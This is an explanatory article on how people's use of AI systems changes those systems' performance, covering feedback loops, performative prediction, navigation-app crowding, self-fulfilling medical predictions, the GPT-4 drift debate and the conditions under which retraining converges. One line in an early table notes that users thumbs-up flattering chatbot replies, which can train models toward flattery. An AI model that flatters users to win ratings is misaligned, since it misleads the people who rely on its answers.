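# How widespread use changes an AI system's own performance

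## What does it mean for users to change an AI system's performance?

The way people use an AI system can change how well it works. Drivers who follow a navigation app's advice alter the traffic the app forecasts. When a shop's customers click on some recommendations and ignore others, they create the records the shop will use to build its next recommender.

The core of such a system is a model, a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets the parameters so that the model's output fits a body of examples, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them, or a large collection of text in which the model has to predict each next word. A deployed model is one that people are using, rather than one still being tested. Its parameters do not change by themselves. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, models like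 the ones behind ChatGPT are static unless somebody intervenes. One such intervention is retraining, in which the developer fits the model again on newer data, some of which the deployed model has influenced. Chatbot developers also train models to increase a number called a reward signal, which they often compute from users' reactions, such as how many answers get a thumbs-up.

### The loop in steps

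A feedback loop is a cycle in which a model's output changes what people do, and what they do changes the model's later performance. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on the subject, open with a bank whose lending model helps to cause the defaults it predicts. With the retraining included, the cycle runs like this:

1. The bank trains a model on old loans and puts it to work.
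2. The model rates an applicant as likely to default, and the bank responds by charging a higher interest rate.
3. The higher payments strain the applicant's budget, and the applicant defaults.
4. The default enters the bank's records, and the bank retrains the model on them.
5. The new model rates similar applicants as bad risks, now with an extra default in the data to support the rating.

By the third step the outcome has changed, and so has the accuracy of the model in use, whatever the bank does next. The last two steps pass the effect on to the model's successor. Recommender systems repeat the same cycle much faster. *Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes a potentially endless cycle in which users' choices form the training data, the trained recommender influences their next choices, and those choices feed the next round of training, with little or no human oversight.

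Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and found five points where a system's decisions can feed back into the decision-making process. A lender's decisions can change who applies, what applicants' records show (a repaid loan raises a credit score), and whether applicants repay. They also determine which cases the lender learns from, because someone who never got a loan never gets to repay one. Finally, decisions can change the people they affect. A news feed, for example, may shift its readers' opinions. On this account, a system retrained on data that would have arrived whatever it had decided has memory but no feedback loop.

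Six routes lead from users' behaviour back to performance. "Retraining" in the table includes training a successor from scratch on newly collected data.

| Route | Everyday example | Does it need retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on predictions | Drivers leaving a concert all take the back road that the app rates fastest, and jam it | No |
| Supplying usage data | Viewers' clicks become the training data for the next version of a video recommender | Yes, unless the current model takes recent clicks as an input |
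| Rating answers | People give a thumbs-up to the chatbot replies that flatter them | Yes |
| Strategic behaviour | Loan applicants change their payment patterns to look safer to a credit model | No |
| Publishing model output | A shopkeeper posts chatbot-written product descriptions, and a developer later collects them as training text | Yes, unless the system searches the web as it answers |
| Abandoning human sources | Programmers ask a chatbot and stop posting questions and answers on a public forum | Yes, with the same exception |

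*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) uses the examples of the concert and the loan applicants to distinguish people's motives. The applicants engage in "strategic behaviour", meaning they try to get a better result from the model. So does a family that fills its shelves after learning that a model predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home. The drivers only want to get home, but the forecast still fails. The shopkeeper isn't trying to influence a model either, although repeated training on the output of earlier models can end in model collapse, a loss of diversity and accuracy.

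Users can also change a system's performance by no longer using it. Pagan and colleagues describe voice assistants that understand native speakers better than non-native speakers. Some non-native speakers stop using them, so the developer receives recordings mostly from native speakers, and the next model understands non-native speakers even less well. This harm is hard for the developer to see because average accuracy can rise when poorly served users leave. In an invented example, an assistant understands 80 native speakers 95% of the time and 20 non-native speakers 75% of the time, so its average accuracy is 91%. If the 20 non-native speakers leave, the average rises to 95% even though the model has not changed.

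### Accuracy, usefulness and social welfare

A model's accuracy is how closely its output matches what turns out to be true, and its usefulness is how much better people do with that output than they would without it. Two hospital models that Fybish and Susnjak discuss show that the two can differ, so one is not a reliable measure of the other.

A readmission model estimates which patients will soon be back in hospital after going home. A high-risk score triggers follow-up care, and if the care works, the patient stays well and the prediction turns out wrong. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have returned, and the extra care keeps 20 of those at home. The share of correct flags falls from 40% to 20% because the care worked. A mortality model predicts which patients will die. A high score can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies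 and the prediction counts as correct, even if treatment would have saved the patient. Anyone who judged the two models by accuracy alone would therefore scrap the readmission model, even though it helped patients, and keep the mortality model.

Social welfare is the total or average net benefit to everyone, including people who never use the system. Each driver who turns onto the back road after the concert adds a little delay for the cars behind and some noise for the people who live there, and has no reason to consider either. Economists call such an effect on others an externality. Drivers will keep switching until both roads take equally long. At that point, no driver can gain by changing route alone, which game theorists call an equilibrium. An equilibrium isn't necessarily good for the group. The app's forecast may be accurate and each driver may be right to consult it, while the crowd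 as a whole gets home later than it would with a different split between the roads.

### Two rival explanations

When a system gets better or worse after its release, its users are only one possible cause. The developer may have changed the model, or the world may have changed for reasons unrelated to the system.

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides a well-known example of the developer's part. The study put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI models that ran ChatGPT at the time. Some questions were about prime numbers. A prime number stays prime, so changes in the world could not explain changes in these scores. On 1,000 such questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. On 50 programming exercises, the share of GPT-4's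 answers that ran and passed the tests without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

Many people took the first version of the paper as proof that GPT-4 had lost ability. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that capability differs from behaviour, since a model may be able to do something and still not do it in response to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows the main run, happens regularly and can change behaviour considerably. In the programming test, the June model had begun to add text around its code, including marks that make code display neatly on a screen, and the test counted this as failure. The revised version of the paper also gives scores with the extra text removed, which show that the code improved, from 52% in March to 70% in June. Formatting also exaggerated an improvement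 on another test. GPT-4's score on questions that required searching Wikipedia rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the surrounding software often could not read the March model's answers.

The result on primes is harder to settle. All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that the March GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", that the June version almost always answered "composite", and that neither actually tested the numbers. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites to their test and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000,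 more than half of which are even and so easy to identify from the last digit. Both groups accept that GPT-4's behaviour changed a lot. The June version no longer wrote out its reasoning when asked to, and the average answer on the prime questions shrank from 638 characters in March to about 4 in June.

It is not known whether users had any part in this. Chen and colleagues note that updates can draw on users' data and feedback as well as on design changes, and that outsiders cannot see how OpenAI makes them. If users' ratings shaped the June version, the feedback loop caused some of the drift, but comparing two versions cannot show this. Narayanan and Kapoor mention another explanation, popular with sceptics, for the complaints about GPT-4 at the time, which is that people notice more of ChatGPT's limitations the more they use it. In that case, the model's performance need not have changed.

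The other rival explanation is a change in the outside world. Fybish and Susnjak call a shift in the data endogenous if the model's deployment caused it and exogenous if something else did, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. The COVID-19 pandemic was an abrupt exogenous shift. Many American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which alerts staff to patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan paused the alerts less than a month after its first COVID-19 admission because nurses said they were getting too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, a 2021 study in JAMA Network Open. The university's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that alerts jumped across the 24 hospitals even though cancelled operations had reduced the number of patients. The jump does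 not prove that the model had become less accurate, since many of the new patients were gravely ill. Correct alerts can also overwhelm a ward that has too few nurses to answer them.

If the model is frozen, updates by the developer can't explain a change in its performance. Ruling out changes in the world that are unrelated to the model's use requires a comparison, for example with similar hospitals where the same model runs but nobody acts on its output.

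### Forecasts that alter what they forecast

The idea that a public forecast can change what it predicts is older than computers. Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers* that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that any widely accepted economic forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". Morgenstern compared the problem to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess the other's next move. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described the opposite case with a fable about a sound bank that fails because a rumour of its insolvency makes depositors withdraw their money. He observed that predictions about Halley's comet, by contrast, do not affect its orbit. In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing on election polls, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing on prices, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react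 to it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, restate the argument with a response function R, where publishing the prediction ŷ leads to the outcome y = R(ŷ). If both numbers lie between 0 and 1 and R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, then at least one forecast satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ) and comes true after publication. Suppose that a candidate's share of the vote is 0.7 − 0.4ŷ, because supporters of a predicted winner stay at home. Publishing 60% produces 46%, publishing 40% produces 54%, and publishing 50% produces 50%. To find the correct forecast, the forecaster has to know R, including how far the public will believe the forecast, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that the forecaster may never learn it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty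 a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. Machine learning long assumed that predictions do not affect the process that generates the data. Performative prediction, the theory that drops this assumption, dates from 2020. It studies models that make a separate prediction about each person instead of one public forecast.

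## How can an unchanged model become more or less accurate once people act on it?

A model with fixed parameters gives the same output for the same input, however many people use it. Its accuracy can still change if people's reactions to its predictions alter the outcomes being predicted, as with the back road after the concert and the hospital's mortality model.

### Crowded roads

Suppose 2,000 drivers set off for home at the same hour. The main road takes 40 minutes however many cars are on it. A side road takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 drivers who use it. An app that has only recorded the side road when it was empty forecasts 20 minutes for that route.

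| Drivers who take the side road | Actual time on the side road | Error of the 20-minute forecast | Average time for all 2,000 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 24 minutes | 4 minutes | 38.4 minutes |
| 500 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 37.5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1,500 | 50 minutes | 30 minutes | 47.5 minutes |

The forecast is the same in every row. It is nearly right when 200 drivers follow it and saves each of them 16 minutes, but when 1,500 follow it, they get home ten minutes later than if they had ignored it. If the app then reports 50 minutes and everyone believes it, the drivers return to the main road, which empties the side road and makes the new forecast wrong too.

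A forecast of 40 minutes comes true if 1,000 drivers take the side road, since neither road is then faster. The forecast is perfectly accurate, but it doesn't help the drivers, who all take 40 minutes, just as they would if the side road did not exist. (In Braess's paradox, a closely related problem, opening a new road makes everyone slower.) The best split puts only 500 drivers on the side road, but it does not last if people choose for themselves, because anyone on the main road can save almost ten minutes by switching.

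AI agents that take the place of drivers also swing from one road to the other. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents repeatedly chose between two roads. In some runs, the researchers replaced an advisory containing a warning with plain numerical reports after round 30. In the next round, 96% to 100% of the agents moved to the road that had been almost empty, and the average trip took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips settled at 67 to 74 minutes. When the researchers made the opposite change, no agent chose the recommended road in the next round, and later trips averaged 91 to 96 minutes. As the title indicates, people given the same warning take the emptier road. Human drivers probably crowd less than copies of one agent because they differ more in how they react to a message.

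Crowding has also happened in practice. In October 2024, travellers in an Italian mountain area followed Google Maps around highway queues and got stuck in jams through the local villages. Incidents like this can't show whether navigation apps make traffic worse overall, because nobody knows what traffic would have been like that evening without them.

In *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024) simulated morning traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome. They reconstructed trips from GPS data and requested routes from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom. They raised the share of cars following the advice from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The remaining cars took roughly fast routes with random deviations, to imitate drivers who know the city imperfectly. They tracked carbon dioxide emissions, which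 reflect congestion and stop-and-go driving.

In heavy traffic, emissions generally fell as the first drivers adopted a service, but the effect of further adoption differed between cities. In Rome, high adoption of four of the six services raised emissions to between 0.5% and 9.1% above the level with no navigation. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut emissions by 19% to 22% when every driver used them. A likely reason is that the services sent Milan's drivers onto major roads that had been lightly used, and Rome's onto roads that were already busy. On an artificial grid of streets where all the cars shared one starting point and one destination, emissions kept falling as adoption rose, even though the routes converged. They levelled off only when a second stream of traffic crossed the first.

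The simulated services relied on typical traffic for the time of day, so they never detected the jams they caused. Cornacchia and colleagues expect that constant feedback between drivers and apps would concentrate traffic further. But the feedback could also spread traffic out, since an app with live data can send later drivers along other routes.

*The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month experiment in which Google tried a remedy on real roads in 10 large US cities. Google picked about 100 congested road segments in each city. On some days, Google Maps steered trips away from those segments whenever another route took about as long, and on others it worked as usual. Fewer than 2% of trips got a different recommendation. Speeds rose by around 2% on the chosen segments and by around 0.35% across all the affected roads, including those that absorbed the diverted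 cars. The gains are small and reported by Google itself, but they imply that its usual advice, which looks for the best route for each driver, left some road capacity unused. The experiment compared two versions of the app, so it can't show how either compares with having no app.

### Crowded trades

A trading signal can fail once many funds act on it. If they all expect a price to rise and buy, they push the price up before most of them have finished buying, and little of the expected gain is left. Schmitt (2026), in *Algometrics*, uses a small model to prove that, of two forecasters, the one with the lower error on past data can have the higher error once traders adopt it.

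Let H be a signal that everyone can see, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ε be random noise with variance σ². While nobody trades on the signal, the outcome is Y = H + ε. A forecaster predicts cH, where c lies between 0 and 1. With c = 1 the forecast uses the whole signal, and a lower c makes it more cautious. Once traders act on the forecast, their trades push the outcome the other way:

Y = H − γαcH + ε

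Here α is how heavily traders use the forecast and γ is how strongly their trades move the outcome. Subtracting the outcome from the forecast and averaging the square gives the expected error:

error = (c(1 + γα) − 1)² + σ²

With σ² = 0.25, the full forecast (c = 1) has an error of 0.25 on past data, where γα = 0, and a cautious forecast (c = 0.25) has an error of 0.81. The two errors are equal at γα = 0.6. At γα = 1, the full forecast has an error of 1.25 and the cautious one 0.50. The traders who rely on the full forecast have then cancelled the signal completely, so the outcome is pure noise while the forecaster still predicts H.

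The theorem compares forecasters, each in the market its own users would create, which is the right comparison for someone deciding which one to deploy. But the result depends on the model's assumption that trades are proportional to the forecast, which means the cautious forecaster's users also trade a quarter as much. Traders who kept the full forecast and placed smaller orders would lower α and reduce the forecast's accuracy less. The theorem is therefore as much a reason to limit the size of the crowd's trades as it is to make forecasts cautious.

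Schmitt offers no market data of his own but cites two pieces of evidence that fit the theory. McLean and Pontiff (2016) found that published patterns in stock returns lose predictive power after they become widely known, and in August 2007 many funds with similar strategies failed at the same time. A published pattern may also fade because it was partly a coincidence in the original data.

### When treatment follows the forecast

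When many people act on a forecast, they usually make it look inaccurate, but in medicine, acting on a forecast can make it look accurate while patients suffer. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows when this happens, measuring accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). For a model that predicts survival, the AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who survives had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who dies, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

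Their main example concerns radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model learns from past records that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from those who benefited.

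An invented example illustrates what happens to the AUC. Of 200 patients, 100 have slow-growing tumours, and 70 of these survive for six months with or without treatment. Of the 100 with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with treatment and 20 without it. The table compares this case with an invented heart model whose high scores lead doctors to prescribe an effective drug. In both cases, doctors treat the second group (patients with slow-growing tumours or low risk) as before.

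| | Before the model guides treatment | After | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy: six-month survivors | 40 of 100 with fast tumours, 70 of 100 with slow | 20 of 100 with fast tumours, 70 of 100 with slow | Rises from 0.65 to 0.75 |
| Heart drug: patients who have a heart attack | 40 of 100 at high risk, 10 of 100 at low risk | 20 of 100 at high risk, 10 of 100 at low risk | Falls from 0.70 to 0.60 |

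Use of the radiotherapy model causes 20 deaths and its AUC rises, while use of the heart model prevents 20 heart attacks and its AUC falls. This happens because the AUC is higher when the gap in outcomes between the two groups is wider, whatever caused the gap. Withholding a useful treatment from the group with the poor outlook widens the gap, and helping that group narrows it.

van Amsterdam and colleagues proved the general result for a deliberately simple setting. Patients fall into two groups, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment helps both groups at least a little, then a policy of treating only patients with a good outlook always leaves the AUC as high as before or higher. Whether that policy does harm depends on what came before it. If doctors used to treat everyone, the policy has taken a useful treatment away from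 the patients with the poor outlook. If they used to treat no one, it has given one to the patients with the good outlook. A rise in the AUC looks the same in either case. The model's accuracy on historical data doesn't enter into the proof at all, so an excellent score in testing is no protection.

A calibration check would detect the problem in the radiotherapy case, but it would not show whether the model had done harm. A model is well calibrated if, among the patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, about 40% survive. After the radiotherapy model is deployed, only 20% of the patients with that forecast survive, so it fails the check. But the heart model would also fail, because it gave a 40% risk to a group in which only 20% went on to have heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a model calibrated on the old data stays calibrated in use only if it changes nobody's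 treatment, or if the treatments it changes make no difference to outcomes. For a model meant to improve treatment, perfect calibration before and after deployment is therefore a sign that it has had no effect. Epidemic forecasts can be misread in a similar way. *Performative paternalism* explains that people may keep their distance more strictly as an outbreak worsens, which makes a model that predicted unchecked growth look wrong.

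Self-fulfilling predictions also prevent people from collecting the evidence that could correct them. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that does the work of failing lungs, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient is not offered ECMO and dies. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital will not find out, because it never uses ECMO to treat them. Updating the model on these deaths could lower its estimate to 0%.

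Evidence is lost even when the prediction was right. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss coma patients whose doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome. Afterwards, nobody can tell which patients would have died anyway and which might have recovered. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* therefore counts a prediction as self-fulfilling even when acting on it changes how the patient dies but not whether they die.

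These examples are hypothetical or concern doctors' own predictions. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used simulations to estimate how acting on a model's predictions affects its accuracy, drawing on 130,000 intensive care admissions at hospitals in New York and Boston. They varied how often doctors followed a model's predictions and how well the resulting treatment worked. When a model for deaths and another for acute kidney injury were used together, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, although neither model changed. This makes sense because a kidney alert that leads to good treatment may also prevent a death that the mortality model predicted.

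Models trained after such interventions also did worse. A mortality model built once the kidney model was in use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged. Retraining a mortality model once, on records that its own use had shaped, lowered its specificity by 9% to 39%. The models in these comparisons still had to catch 90% of deaths, so they did worse by raising more false alarms. The researchers simulated only simple yes-or-no models, and hospitals seldom know in advance how often staff will follow an alert or how well the response will work. Vaid and colleagues concluded that hospitals may have to record when staff use a model. Without that record, an analyst can't tell whether a flagged patient survived because the alert was wrong or because staff acted on it.

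### Practice and habit

Users can also get better results from a fixed model as they become better at using it. After months with a chatbot, someone may have learned to supply the background it needs, split up long tasks, and check the kinds of answers it tends to get wrong. Their results improve even though the chatbot's answers to a given prompt are no better than before.

Usage logs can easily mislead about whether people are learning to use a system better. If the people who get poor results give up, the average success rate among the remaining users rises even though nobody has learned anything, as with the voice assistant that non-native speakers abandoned. Following the same people over time avoids this error, but experienced users may bring harder tasks, so their success rate can stay flat while their skill grows. A fair test has to give the same tasks to people with different amounts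 of practice, and follow those who quit as well as those who stay.

A tool can change habits on a larger scale when it makes an alternative more convenient. Jerch, La Nauze and Peng studied live bus and train tracking in Google Maps, which reached 128 transit systems at different times. Three years after the feature arrived, ridership per person was 14% higher, and surveys indicated that commuters had switched from cars. Live transit tracking can therefore reduce traffic on roads that the same app's driving directions might crowd.

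People who are used to finding what they need at the top of a page may also trust the top result out of habit and click it without comparing the options. Their clicks then seem to confirm that it was the best result.

### Measuring a model's influence

Records from before deployment can't show how people will react to a model. Schmitt proves this with the equation Y = μ(H) + βA + ε, in which μ(H) is the expected outcome when nobody acts, A is the action that the forecast triggers and β is the effect of that action. When nobody acts, A is 0 and βA vanishes, so a market in which trades have no effect and one in which they ruin the forecast will have identical histories. More data of the same kind won't help. To estimate β, somebody has to vary A, preferably at random.

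In *An engine not a camera* (2024), Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt set out to measure a search engine's performative power. This concept, from *Performative Power* (2022), is the largest change in an outcome for the average user that a platform could cause by running its algorithm differently. An earlier observational study of search advertising gives a sense of scale. By the calculation in *Performative Power*, moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing, or 21% of the second slot's usual rate.

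For ordinary search results, the researchers built a browser extension that rearranged the page before the user saw it. It worked as follows:

1. A participant typed a query into Google or Bing as usual.
2. The extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds and assigned the query at random to one of several arrangements. Some left the page alone, some swapped two results, and others hid adverts or shopping boxes.
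3. If the participant reloaded the page or repeated the query, the arrangement stayed the same.
4. The extension recorded the position of the click but not the query or the site.

Over five months, 85 participants made about 57,000 clicks, nearly all of them on Google. Google's first-ranked result got 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when the extension moved it down one place. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On pages with a shopping box, demotion combined with the adverts and boxes above it reduced its clicks by 66%.

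Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. Clicks alone would therefore seem to support almost any order of the top three. The experiment could separate the effect of relevance from that of position because it showed different results in the same place. Google's original first result got more clicks at the top than the second or third result did when moved there. The ranking therefore did reflect relevance, but clicks in normal use exaggerated the differences between results.

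The participants were acquaintances and other people the team had approached personally, though the European Commission had reported an effect of similar size for British users in its case against Google's shopping service. A more basic limit is that the swaps were small enough for users not to notice. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's case ended after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse. The measurements therefore show how a swap affects the next click, but not how much people would still trust a search engine after a year of bad rankings.

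The design also assumes that how results are arranged in one search does not affect behaviour in another. This is reasonable for web pages but false for roads, where a driver who follows new advice changes the traffic for everyone else. Google's experiment therefore switched whole cities between two kinds of routing instead of randomly assigning individual drivers to one or the other.

A company may not know whether its predictions have any influence. Ordinary monitoring detects drift, meaning a change in the incoming data, but not its cause. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying predictions that influence the future*, propose a test for streams of data. Applied to a spam filter, the test would divide messages into bands by some feature, such as length, and label the bands alternately "spam" and "not spam" regardless of what the messages contain. After a fixed number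 of messages it would swap the labels, and later swap them again. If spammers send more of whatever gets through, their messages will increase in the bands labeled "not spam" and shift to the other bands after each swap. A seasonal change in email would not follow the swaps.

On artificial data, the method reliably found strong effects but often missed weak ones when the periods between swaps were short. When there was no effect, it still reported one in up to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues regard that rate as low, but it is higher than one would hope given their significance threshold of 1%. The method also has a practical drawback, because a company must deliberately give some of its users arbitrary answers.

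No hospital could do that with forecasts of death. It could compare patients before and after it introduced a model, but other things change in the meantime. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, tested an admission model on a hospital's records from 2018 to 2023 and found substantial drift that need not have come from the model's own use. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which chance decides which caregivers have access to the model. The trial's result depends on how patients in the two groups fare, not on the model's accuracy.

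Balcarcel and colleagues agree that such trials are the best test, but warn that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. As an alternative, they suggest models that estimate a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. In the radiotherapy example, such a model would estimate that patients with fast-growing tumours have a 40% chance of survival with radiation and 20% without, so the hospital would see that radiation helps them. If the estimates come from ordinary records rather than a trial, their accuracy depends on whether the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the patient's survival.

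## Does repeated retraining settle down, and how good is the result?

Once people use a retrained model, it changes the data again, which calls for more retraining. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the theory, gives conditions under which this cycle ends and describes how good the final model is.

### Stable and optimal models

Let θ (theta) stand for a model's parameters, and let D(θ) be the data that the world will produce if somebody deploys that model. D is called the distribution map. It allows for changes both in who appears in the data and in what happens to them. In Fybish and Susnjak's hospital examples, a triage model may change which patients come in, while the readmission model changes how they fare afterwards. If D(θ) is the same for every model, predictions have no influence on the data and ordinary machine learning applies.

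A loss function scores each prediction, for instance by squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. Let Risk(θ, D(φ)) be the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ (phi) produces. The main definitions are then:

- **Repeated risk minimisation** is the formal version of retraining. The developer deploys the current model θₜ, and the next model θₜ₊₁ is the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θₜ)).
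- **A performatively stable model** θ* is the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ*)). It is the best fit to the data from its own deployment, so retraining leaves it unchanged.
- **A performatively optimal model** is the θ with the lowest Risk(θ, D(θ)), which judges each candidate on the data it would itself produce. This quantity is the performative risk.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, but the example works equally well with loans. Suppose a bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If it treated everyone alike, 70% of group A and 30% of group B would repay. But it offers better terms to people it expects to repay, so for every four points a forecast is above or below 50%, the repayment rate moves one more point in the same direction. The model has a single parameter, the distance of its forecasts from 50%.

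| Model | Forecast for A and B | Actual repayment in A and B | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, from old records | 70%, 30% | 75%, 25% | 0.190 |
| Second | 75%, 25% | 76.3%, 23.8% | 0.181 |
| Third | 76.3%, 23.8% | 76.6%, 23.4% | 0.179 |
| Stable | 76.7%, 23.3% | 76.7%, 23.3% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 90%, 10% | 80%, 20% | 0.170 |

Each retraining removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model, whose forecasts match the repayment rates that result from using it. The optimal model forecasts repayment rates of 90% for group A and 10% for group B. When the bank uses it, both forecasts are off by ten points, yet it has the lowest error of any model. On the stable model's data, the same forecasts would do worse than the stable model, with an error of 0.197. But using the optimal model moves the repayment rates closer to 100% and 0%, which makes repayment easier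 to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, and distinguish it from learning, which means fitting the data as they are. The bank's lower error comes partly at the expense of group B, whose repayment rate drops to 20%.

A developer can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that confirming it is optimal would require knowing the data that every other model would produce. The data from a stable model contain no sign that a better one exists, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers.

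### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining leads to a single stable model if the data and the loss meet these conditions:

- **Sensitivity.** When the parameters change, the data change by at most ε times as much. The measure of change in the data is the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that data points would have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
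- **Smoothness.** When a data point or a parameter shifts, the slope of the loss, which training follows downhill, changes by at most β times as much.
- **Strong convexity.** Plotted against the parameters, the loss is a bowl with a curvature of at least γ everywhere. It therefore has one lowest point, and its sides keep getting steeper away from that point.
- **Weak influence.** The sensitivity ε is smaller than γ/β.

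Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If two models' parameters differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε, so the slopes of their risks differ by at most εβ. In a bowl with curvature γ, that change in slope moves the lowest point by at most εβ/γ. Retraining therefore brings the two models closer together whenever εβ/γ is below 1. In the loan example it is 0.25. At 0.5, ten rounds remove more than 99.9% of the initial distance, but at 0.95 they may remove only 40%.

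If εβ/γ is above 1, a correction to the model can shift the data by more than the error it was meant to fix, so the next correction has to be larger. This does not happen in every such system, because εβ/γ is a worst-case figure. But for each of the conditions, Perdomo and colleagues constructed a case in which that condition fails and retraining never converges.

Retraining may never settle if the loss is a straight line in the model's parameter instead of a bowl-shaped curve. Suppose the loss is yθ, the parameter θ can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ, where ε is a small positive number. If θ starts at 1, y is slightly positive, so retraining minimizes the loss by setting θ to −1. That makes y slightly negative, and the next retraining returns θ to 1. The model alternates between these extremes forever, however small ε is, because a straight-line loss is lowest at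 one end of the range whenever y is not zero.

A cutoff can also prevent convergence. Suppose a school gives extra help to a group of similar students whenever a model puts their chance of graduating below 50%. With help they all graduate, and without it none do. A forecast of 100% leads to no help and no graduates, so the retrained model forecasts 0%. The school then helps them all, they graduate, and the next forecast is 100%. No forecast is stable here. Cutoffs are common in medicine and education. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite Wisconsin's public schools, where they say the likelihood of graduation jumps at the cutoff for extra help.

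If the data respond smoothly to the model and the model's parameters have a limited range, a stable model exists. But when the model strongly influences the data, finding a stable one may be impractical. Farina and Perdomo cite a 2026 proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Nobody knows an efficient method for doing that.

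### How far the stable model is from the best one

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that the parameters of a stable and an optimal model differ by at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. In the loan example, this means the two models' forecasts can differ by at most 25 percentage points, and they actually differ by about 13. The limit is proportional to ε, so retraining ends near the best model when predictions have little influence, but the limit can be too loose to be very useful when they have a lot.

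The kind of influence matters as well as its strength. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that in a simple regression problem, retraining finds the optimal model if predictions shift only the average outcome, but not if they also change the spread of outcomes. Suppose a price always averages 1, and a forecast of θ gives it a standard deviation of 1 + θ because high forecasts attract speculators. Retraining settles on a forecast of 1, which is right on average but has a mean squared error of 4. A forecast of 0 is too low on average, but its mean squared error is only 2 because the price fluctuates less. The same problem arises in the loan example, because any change in the average of a yes-or-no outcome also changes its spread.

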